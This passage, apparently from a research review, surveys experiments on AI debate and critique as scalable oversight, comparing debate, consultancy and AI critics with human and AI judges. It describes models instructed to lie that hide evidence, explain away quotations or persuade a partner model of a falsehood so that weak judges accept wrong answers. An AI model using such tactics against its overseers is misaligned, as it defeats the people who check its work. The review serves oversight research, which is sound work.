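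Mercier concludes from this work that people are biased and undemanding when they produce arguments and better when they evaluate other people's. He therefore thinks that more disagreement leads to better outcomes, because people spend more of their time evaluating. *Reasoning and Argumentation* qualifies this argument for debate: discussion seems to help when participants disagree but have common incentives and an open mind. Debaters trained to beat each other do not meet that condition, even if the judge keeps an open mind.

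The solutions to these puzzles are also unusually easy for a judge to check. The argument about Linda contains everything the judge needs to check it, which leaves little room for a convincing false reply. An opponent might say that one cannot assume anything about Linda's marriage because the puzzle does not mention it. This sounds reasonable and could unsettle a judge who has just understood the solution, but a judge who goes through the two cases again will see that the argument assumes only that Linda is either married or not.

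The accountant has no such test. When one debater mentions soft clay at four metres and the other replies that the piles go down to rock at twelve, she can follow the reply, since twelve is deeper than four. She cannot tell from this whether the rock is sound, or whether piles of that length are strong enough for the machinery. She is therefore good at recognising a valid objection on the points she can check and poor at it on the others, which are presumably where the liar will choose to argue.

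### Objections people write and objections they receive

None of these experiments compared the accuracy of people who wrote objections to an answer with that of people who read objections written by someone else. The experiments were not found through a thorough search for that comparison, so it may exist elsewhere. Koriat and colleagues measured accuracy but had people write all their own reasons. Trouche, Sander and Mercier supplied the arguments, and many people changed their minds, but we can't infer from this how they would have done by writing objections themselves.

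It isn't obvious which group would do better. Supplied objections can give the judge facts and lines of reasoning that she would never have found, without any effort on her part. But she understands the objections she writes herself and has no reason to suspect the writer's motives. Nemeth's advice to spend days writing pages against one's own decision relies on these advantages of self-written objections. It may be good advice for a manager who knows the business, but it wouldn't help the accountant much, who could spend the same days on the survey without discovering what matters on page 140.

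A fair comparison would separate who wrote the objections from how good they were. One group could write its own, and each member of a second group could read what a member of the first had written. Both groups would then have the same objections, so any difference between them would come from the writing. A third group could read an expert's objections, which would show how much the quality of the objections matters. The experimenters would also need to include plenty of correct answers for people to attack. Otherwise the groups would get credit for every answer they rejected, even when their reasons were bad.

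## When the judge cannot see the evidence

Experimenters can make a judge depend on other people's arguments by hiding the evidence from her. The accountant hasn't read the geological survey, so she can't discover the soft clay on page 140 by reasoning alone. AI researchers call this set-up *information asymmetry*, and debate has had some of its clearest successes there, with both human and AI judges. But most of the gain seems to come from the judge receiving evidence for both answers. Only one experiment described below tried to isolate the effect of the debaters' replies to each other. The replies added little, though the judge in that experiment was an AI.

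In these debates, both debaters have all the facts, the judge has none, and one debater wants her to choose the wrong answer. This differs from a hidden profile, in which each group member holds some of the facts and everyone wants the right answer.

### One debate, step by step

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. They kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are fictional, judges could seldom guess the answer. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

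One QuALITY story is about a ship, controlled by a machine, that carries off a group of people. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. Under Michael's rules, a debate on this question could go as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and gives each a probability of 50%.
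2. Each debater writes an opening statement of up to 750 characters without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of these can be quotations, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are genuine. The honest debater quotes the machine's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest debater quotes the same remark and says that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.
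3. The judge sees both statements at the same moment, because the liar often takes longer to write and the delay could give him away. She revises her probabilities and asks where the story mentions bounty hunters.
4. The debaters answer in turn. The honest one says that the story never mentions them, and quotes the machine's assurance that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.
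5. The judge either stops or gives up 0.05 points of her score for another round.

No quotation can prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters. But the dishonest debater has also read the story, and he could probably win by quoting a single line about them. He doesn't quote one, which is evidence against him. A judge with only one adviser never gets this kind of evidence, because nobody else is looking for the line.

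### Readers who gained nothing from the arguments

The earlier experiments let the judge see the story but gave her too little time to read it properly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters of prose and one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because they are harder to defend.

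The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question. Each worker alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments. The questions were different in each condition. In about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. The quotations therefore improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

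In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the researchers added a rebuttal to each side's single statement. Professional writers attacked the existing arguments, again with quotations. The judges, the best 16 of 32 candidates, had five minutes for each judgement and could consult the story. When they saw the quotations without the arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time, both before and after the second set of quotations. When they also saw the arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time after the opening statements and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant.

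The judges could also abstain. When the researchers changed the scoring so that abstaining was the better choice for a judge less than 75% sure, judges gave wrong answers 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the lack of benefit, because the researchers rated the quality of a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

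Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges. Their 19 participants, who acted as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Between February and August 2023, they completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that someone who had read the stories would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had dubious answers.

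Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Debate judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story, and consultancy judges saw 5.8%. Debate judges did better with less evidence, so the amount of evidence cannot explain their advantage. However, two people with opposite aims chose the debate judges' evidence, whereas dishonest consultants, who deceived the judge 40% of the time, could leave out whatever hurt their case.

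To measure calibration, the researchers grouped final verdicts into bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The average gap was 11 percentage points in debate and 17 in consultancy. Even in debate, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

Debate looks less effective by the judges' scores than by their accuracy. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Debate judges averaged −0.89, only slightly better, and consultancy judges averaged −1.24. If debate judges had reported 84% confidence in every verdict, they would have averaged about −0.63 before the penalty for extra rounds. That penalty explains only part of the gap between −0.63 and −0.89. The rest arose because the judges' confidence did not match their accuracy, which made their choice of answer much more useful than their stated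 certainty about it.

Michael and colleagues then read the roughly 25 wrong verdicts under each procedure to find out why they were wrong. An error could have several causes, and the table shows the main ones.

| What went wrong | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
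| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge stopped just after changing her mind | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Better debaters and more patient judges could correct many of the debate errors. A more skilful consultant would probably make the main consultancy error worse by hiding evidence better. However, the researchers did not report how often judges who stopped after one round were right, so we cannot tell from the table how much stopping early raised the risk of a mistake.

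The experiment had other weaknesses. The researchers added consultancy in June, months after the debates had begun, and the group of participants changed over time. They also replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 and found no advantage for debate. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

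### AI debaters who pick their best argument

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in 2024. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another model, which had not seen the story, estimated how likely each version was to persuade a judge, and the version it rated highest went into the debate. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater had 150 words per argument. Consultants had 300 words, so judges had about the same amount to read either way. A program checked every quotation against the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked whether it matched.

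The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. These judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Unaided judges, who saw only the question and the answers, were right 60% of the time, though on a separate batch of questions. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than those who read a finished transcript.

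As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time in debate, 54% in consultancy and 48% unaided. The AI judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, faults that the human judges mostly did not share. The AI judges were also overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident in debates. The human judges gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

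Khan and colleagues compared debaters of different strengths. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the extra skill helped the side with the correct answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts. Human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debating models. The researchers made debaters more persuasive by selecting or revising their arguments, not by training them to win, so these results do not show what such training would do.

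### Why debate helped in some experiments and not others

The table below compares the four experiments with human judges, leaving out GPT-4's debates for Michael and colleagues.

| Experiment | Access to the story | Exchange | Accuracy in debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | One statement each | 72% | 73% with quotations but no arguments |
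| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for five minutes | Statement and rebuttal | 72% | 75% with quotations but no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | 2.7 rounds on average | 84% | 74% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | Three rounds | 88% | 78% in consultancy, 60% unaided |

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit from debate and Parrish did not. Their debaters always had to expect another rebuttal, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not look at the story. Khan's results count against the first two reasons, since debate also helped when the number of rounds was fixed and the judge asked nothing. The time limit does not obviously explain the difference either, since judges in Parrish's pilot tests did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

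Quotation checking doesn't explain the difference either, because Parrish's writers also took their quotations directly from the text. But checking probably matters a great deal when the judge can't see the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. When they removed quotations from the debates, an AI judge's accuracy fell.

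Debater skill probably explains some of the difference between Michael's results with human debaters and with GPT-4. But in Khan's first trial with human judges, GPT-4 debaters still did better than consultants without selecting among several arguments, so the instructions to the models or the choice of judges may also have mattered. Skill is less likely to explain Parrish's results, since the writers were professionals and their arguments were good.

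That leaves access to the story, and a judge who can search it for herself has less need of debaters. But I think the difference in comparison groups matters just as much. Parrish asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations. Michael and Khan asked whether a judge does better with quotations and arguments from both sides than with one side's case or, in Khan's experiment, with nothing at all. The answer could be no to the first question and yes to the second without the experiments contradicting each other.

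### Fairer comparisons

Khan's human judges were right 28 percentage points more often in debate than unaided, but the unaided judges had not seen any of the story. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that this baseline is weak because the judge in a debate gets more information. The accountant would also do better than an unaided judge if someone gave her a photocopy of page 140 without any debate.

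As described earlier, a weakness of consultancy is that a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Khan's AI judge scored 54%, so it believed truthful consultants only 8 percentage points more often than untruthful ones. It could have believed 94% of the truthful ones and 86% of the others, for example. Kenton and colleagues made consultancy less artificial by letting the consultant choose its answer, and still found that AI judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate.

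Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing methods of overseeing AI, because a judge can be accurate without checking anything. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would be just as accurate, but she would still believe it if it started lying.

They calculate an adviser's advantage from telling the truth as

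agent score difference = log *p*ₜ − log *p*ₓ

Here *p*ₜ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an adviser argues for it, and *p*ₓ is the probability that she gives the false answer after an adviser argues for it. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so their difference is zero.

This measure and accuracy can favour different procedures. Suppose a consultancy judge assigns 80% probability to the true answer after hearing a case for it, and 60% to the false answer after hearing a case for that. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 in natural logarithms. She assigns the true answer 40% in the second case, so its average probability across the two cases is 60%. In a debate where both sides speak at once, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored. If she assigns the true answer 60%, the difference is log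 0.6 − log 0.4, or about 0.41. The true answer's average probability is the same under both procedures, but debate gives the adviser more reason to be honest.

In a small trial with 100 mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as judge, debate had the highest agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than both letting the judge answer alone and letting it read one argument without asking questions, perhaps because a conversation gave the consultant more chances to persuade the judge. Like the other experiments with AI debaters, the trial used models instructed to lie, and a model that lied in pursuit of its own goals might be better at it.

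The measure is useful for choosing a training method, but it doesn't show whether judges benefit from the argument or from the evidence that comes with it. An uninformed judge at 50% produces a difference of zero, and any procedure that gives her good evidence will probably improve on that.

### Two advisers who never hear each other

To separate the evidence from the argument, the judge needs a case for each answer from advisers who cannot reply to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, call this *double consultancy*. A small language model argued over 433 QuALITY questions, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts to make it less trusting and better calibrated. They compared four procedures:

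- In *single consultancy*, the judge read one side's case, which was the wrong one half the time, and was right 68% of the time.
- In *ensembled consultancy*, it judged the two cases separately and the researchers averaged the probabilities. It was right 72% of the time.
- In double consultancy, it read both cases together and was right 75% of the time.
- In debate, it read both cases and each side had seen the other's opening statement before writing its second one. It was right 77% of the time.

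Averaging helps when one case is much stronger than the other. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% probability after reading the case for A, and gives answer B a 60% probability after reading the case for B, which leaves 40% for A. Both advisers persuaded her, but A's average probability is 65%, so she chooses A.

Debate's advantage over single consultancy was nine percentage points. Hearing from both sides separately accounts for four of these, and reading the cases together accounts for another three. The replies account for at most two, and even those may come from a difference in training, because the researchers trained the debaters to win debates and the consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent. In a further test, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which had no replies, as after two-turn debates.

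Khan's tests with AI judges gave similar results. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater had seen the other's argument. The judge also did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The arguments seem to have helped the dishonest debater explain away the evidence, which is the danger of letting a defender reply.

When AI judges cannot see the story being debated, most of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from letting them compare evidence for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether their debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge failed to benefit from good refutations. Their debaters ran on a small model by the standards of 2024, and stronger debaters might make better use of a reply.

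None of these experiments included double consultancy with human judges, so the share for them is unknown. Parrish's results suggest that it is small, at least when people can also look at the story. Of the 16 Khan judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. But the honest side's failure to answer its opponent contributed to 21% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael's experiment and 26% in Khan's. A good reply might have changed the verdict in those cases.

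Debates about short stories may also require little refutation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an objection that verified quotations and privileged access to the text limit how far QuALITY experiments can test debate's theoretical advantages. If a good quotation can settle a question, a debater may not need to find the flaw in a long chain of reasoning.

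Evidence and refutation are also hard to separate completely. When one debater tells the accountant about the soft clay, the other replies that the piles will go down to rock. This reply answers the objection and also gives her a new fact. In double consultancy, the second adviser would have to mention the piles without knowing that the clay had come up. An opponent's argument can therefore help a debater choose which evidence to show the judge, even if the judge ignores the refutation.

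## When the judge can see the whole problem

Suppose the accountant has the engineer's one-page calculation that the new plant's foundations are strong enough. According to the page, 40 piles can carry 20 tonnes each, or 800 tonnes in all, and the machinery weighs 600 tonnes. The page also lists a 300-tonne concrete floor, which the engineer forgot to include in the load. A critic who points this out gives her no information that wasn't already on the page. She can add 300 to 600 herself and see that the load is too heavy.

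Debates in which the judge can see the whole problem test refutation better than debates about a story the judge can't read, because the opponent can help only by finding what the judge missed. This setup works best with problems that contain everything needed to solve them, such as code and logic puzzles. In a debate about a chemistry question, a debater can still mention a fact that the judge never learned.

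In 2024, AI judges that could see the whole problem gained little or nothing from debate compared with answering alone. In 2026, some AI judges gained a lot from a single critique, and further argument added nothing. People also find more faults when an AI points them out, but this does not necessarily make their verdicts more accurate.

### Weak judges in 2024

Kenton and colleagues took 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. The judge saw everything the debaters saw in the other six, which covered school mathematics, logic, graduate-level science, college subjects, common misconceptions, and questions with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models each served as judge.

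Debate also beat consultancy on these questions when the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. It compared much less favourably with the judge answering alone. The table gives the results for the five sets without images or hidden articles.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
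| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to benefit much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain from copies of itself. Debate helped the two judges of intermediate strength slightly or not at all. One *p*-value of 0.037 among four comparisons is not strong evidence. On the questions with images, judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and answering alone.

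When the debater or consultant chose which answer to defend, judges were less likely to accept a wrong answer in debate than in consultancy, but they also rejected a few more of the right ones. Because 84% of the chosen answers on the five text-only sets were right, there were few mistakes to catch and many right answers to cast doubt on, as in the earlier example of a critic facing mostly correct answers. Overall accuracy was about the same in both formats for the strongest judge and lower in debate for the weaker ones.

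Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges were also unfamiliar with judging arguments, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. The researchers attribute this to weak judges relying on their own poor reasoning and disregarding better reasoning from the debaters.

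### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used much newer models and a looser procedure in which nobody has to defend an assigned answer:

1. A strong model, the *proposer*, writes a solution to a problem.
2. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and commits itself to agreeing or disagreeing.
3. Both speak twice. They speak at the same time, so neither can answer a speech until the next round.
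4. A weaker model, which has seen the problem, the solution and the speeches, judges whether the solution is correct.

The comparison was with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems, whose solutions they could check with hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and must use it to produce another grid exactly.

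They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. For the verdict "correct", let *TP* be the number of solutions the judge rightly calls correct, *FP* the number it wrongly calls correct, and *FN* the number of correct solutions it rejects. Then

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

The same calculation for the verdict "incorrect" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 74%, but its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is about 0.43.

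The table gives the gains in macro-F1, multiplied by 100. The middle column compares a judge that read the solution and one message from the critic with a judge that read only the solution.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Full debate against consultancy | One critique against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 |
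| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points in the last two. The last column matters most for the central question because it compares a judge who has a critic with one who has to find the flaws alone. In that column, three of the five judges improved substantially, unlike Kenton's judges.

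Macro-F1 makes the improvement look larger than accuracy does. Judges made mistakes in 19% of the Gemini consultancies and 8% of the debates. The rates were 30% and 19% for the Opus models, and 20% and 12% for the larger Qwen models. Most of the mistakes that debate removed were cases where judges accepted a wrong solution. These fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts for Gemini, from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus and from 16.0% to 8.7% for Qwen. If developers used these verdicts as rewards, each such mistake would reward a model for a wrong solution.

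One programming problem shows how the critic helped. The program had to build a tree, in which each node can branch into others, so that the sizes of all the subtrees added up to a requested total. A node's subtree contains that node and everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, which is 3 for the top node and 1 for each of two nodes beneath it. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than the number of nodes, so it wrongly accepted 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge ran through the problem's examples, found that they worked and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it and made up a test that the program failed.

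Critics sometimes helped by confirming a solution rather than refuting it. When the Opus judge read only the solution, it often failed to solve the puzzle itself and rejected the right answer. These mistaken rejections made up 21% of its verdicts. With one message from the critic, they almost disappeared, while endorsements of wrong answers rose slightly, from 16% to 19%. In that pairing, the critic helped mainly because it could confirm correct solutions, which an opponent assigned to attack every solution could not have done.

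### How much of the gain came from the instructions

The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example before giving a verdict. Elasky and colleagues noticed that a judge following them sometimes invented errors. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, citing a bug that the previous line of code prevented.

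When Elasky and colleagues removed the sceptical instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 69 to 77 in consultancy but hardly changed in debate. This reduced debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they treat the smaller figure as more reliable. They did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler instructions, so the gains there may also be too high.

### What the critic and the judge each need

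Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is without a critique, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the earlier formula for the gain from a critic, these conditions correspond roughly to the critic finding flaws that the judge missed and the judge recognising those flaws.

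In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the critic was clearly better than the judge. In the other two, the small Qwen critic was less than one point better than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so being better at checking was not enough on its own to make debate work.

The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see whether the judge had checked anything for itself. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 91% of these debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. A critic seems to have made these two judges check less. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that a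 program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

This seems to conflict with Kenton's finding that reasoning step by step did not help judges. But checking an argument helps only a judge who can do it correctly, and the judges in the successful pairings were far more capable than GPT-3.5 or Gemma.

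In the successful pairings, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's own, as they would have if the judges had simply copied the critic. The transcripts suggest that the judges did more than that, but this evidence relies on labels from a single AI reviewer that no person checked. Copying would matter if a critic might lie, because Elasky's critics were trying to give correct answers, and a judge who defers to such a critic could be helpless against one arguing for a wrong answer.

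Another test supports the idea that the gap between critic and judge matters. The larger Qwen model replaced the original judge for the debates it had already generated. The new judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When the instructions were also simplified, the advantage fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

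Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. In every pairing, either both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment did not test how a good critic would affect a careless judge. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, making it hard to separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

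In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three, and replies had only a small effect in debates about hidden stories. This is fairly consistent evidence that AI judges get most of the benefit from the first objection.

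Rebuttals may add little even when a critic is wrong. Critics wrongly rejected 1% to 2% of the puzzle solutions and 3% to 11% of the programs. In one case, a critic tracing a correct program forgot to update a number and concluded that the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge who can follow the correction could have found the mistake by tracing the program, while one who can't is left with two conflicting claims.

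Critics more often made the opposite mistake of approving a wrong solution, in 7% to 20% of all cases. Rebuttals are unlikely to correct this mistake, because a proposer has no reason to argue with a critic who agrees. These results concern verdicts on finished debates, and rebuttals might still help when developers train models to debate.

### Letting the debaters settle it themselves

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests replacing adversarial debate with a search for agreement. Two strong models that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads it and gives the final answer.

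The study used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. Its results are averages over two weak judges, two pairs of models and three sets of questions.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate in which neither side could change its answer | 49.2% |
| A separate case for each answer | 57.0% |
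| A discussion aimed at agreement | 62.1% |

Since one of the two answers was always correct, guessing at random between them would have scored 50%. These judges therefore learned nothing from the debates except which two answers to consider. They did better when the models could not reply to each other, which is further evidence against using rebuttals with weak judges.

The success of the collaborative discussions is weak evidence of the judges' ability. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, accepted the models' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they reached agreement. Most of its remaining mistakes must therefore have come from both models settling on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*. Always believing the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were after the discussions.

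The collaborative method also lost its advantage with better judges. For one pair of models, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but was about 3 points behind with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly trying to find the truth. If one of them were deceptive, it would only have to persuade the other of a falsehood and the judge would almost certainly accept it, whereas in a debate one model would still be arguing for the other answer.

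### How far apart the participants should be

Researchers often have a model debate a copy of itself, which keeps the two sides evenly matched. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues mathematically that debate can then add nothing, because neither debater knows anything the other doesn't. Let *K* be the best score that the better-informed model can achieve alone, and let *η* measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. Then

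gain from debate = √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*.

If *K* is 0.8 and *η* is 0.1, the gain is about 0.006. If *η* is 0.6, the gain is 0.2, so six times as much private knowledge produces about 32 times the benefit. The gain grows roughly with the square of *η* while *η* is small compared with *K*, and roughly in proportion to *η* once it is much larger than *K*.

Young also shows how competition can waste this knowledge. Suppose the best answer needs a contribution from both debaters and would score 1.0, while the answer they reach by guarding their own positions scores 0.7. If each debater earns a bonus of more than 0.3 for guarding its position, both will do so and they will never reach the better answer. This resembles hidden profiles, except that here the debaters have a reason to withhold their facts.

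Elasky's results can be reconciled with the claim that identical debaters are useless, even though each critic was a copy of its proposer. Young's theory concerns how good an answer two models can produce, and it assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly. Such a judge never misses a flaw and has no use for a critic. Elasky's judges did miss flaws, so they could benefit from a critic that knew no more than the proposer but was looking for mistakes. Young's result is therefore more relevant to choosing debaters that can improve an answer than to helping a weak judge assess one.

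The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge is a separate matter. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models as judges and as debaters and compared both ratings with general ability. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning against a judge. The patterns were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, judging hardly improved with ability. Engels and colleagues expected debating skill to have little effect because the two sides work against each other.

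They used these ratings to estimate how often weaker models could successfully oversee a model 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the stronger model would win about 91% of general comparisons. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 9% to 14% for three other oversight games, though a judge guessing between two answers would also be right about half the time. Success became less likely as the overseen model grew stronger.

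### People who receive AI critiques

All the experiments so far in this section used only AI judges, and Young's judge is a mathematical assumption. The closest evidence with human judges comes from Parrish's debates, in which people who could consult the story gained nothing from the arguments. Other researchers have given people a single AI's criticism of a piece of work, with nobody defending the work.

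In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for flaws in AI-written summaries with or without a model's suggestions. With the suggestions, they found more flaws and did not take noticeably longer. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but they also found more of the serious ones. They also rated the summaries lower with the suggestions, which is an improvement only where the ratings given without them were too high.

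In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and trained a model, CriticGPT, to find such bugs. Professional code reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the hidden bugs. The researchers attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries.

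CriticGPT also flagged bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones, so the developers had to choose a balance. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could edit or delete them, wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted comments, which suggests they could recognise at least some of the false ones.

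That is encouraging evidence that people can use objections they wouldn't have found themselves. But McAleese and colleagues rated the critiques, mostly of programs known to contain bugs, so their results don't show how often a critic leads people to reject correct programs.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. One AI reviewer noticed that a paper reported an impossible heart rate because some numbers were in the wrong order. Another was the only reviewer to question a contradiction about whether a device had a protective coating. These flaws resemble the missing floor in the foundation calculation, because an expert can confirm them from the paper itself once someone points them out.

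Newer models still invent flaws. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes AI reviewers that confidently criticised details of figures despite having received only the text of the papers. An author would spot such a mistake immediately, but a judge with forty comments to read might not check the figure.

A detailed critique can also steer people towards the faults it mentions. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper is far too small to rule out chance, but people who start from the same list of faults may well share its mistakes.

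## Judges who already hold a view, and panels of judges

People who read the same critique may share its mistakes, but they also start with mistaken beliefs of their own. The accountant may have trusted the surveying firm for ten years before the debate about its survey. Judges in the experiments on hidden stories seldom had prior beliefs like that.

In two experiments about real-world facts, people were more accurate after a debate than before it. Compared with consultancy, debate mainly stopped judges from giving up correct answers. It did not get them to correct wrong answers more often. Having several judges vote may improve accuracy a little. Discussing the question after a debate made people more confident but not more accurate.

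### How a prior belief changes the weight of an argument

A judge who updates her beliefs consistently multiplies her prior odds by the strength of the new evidence:

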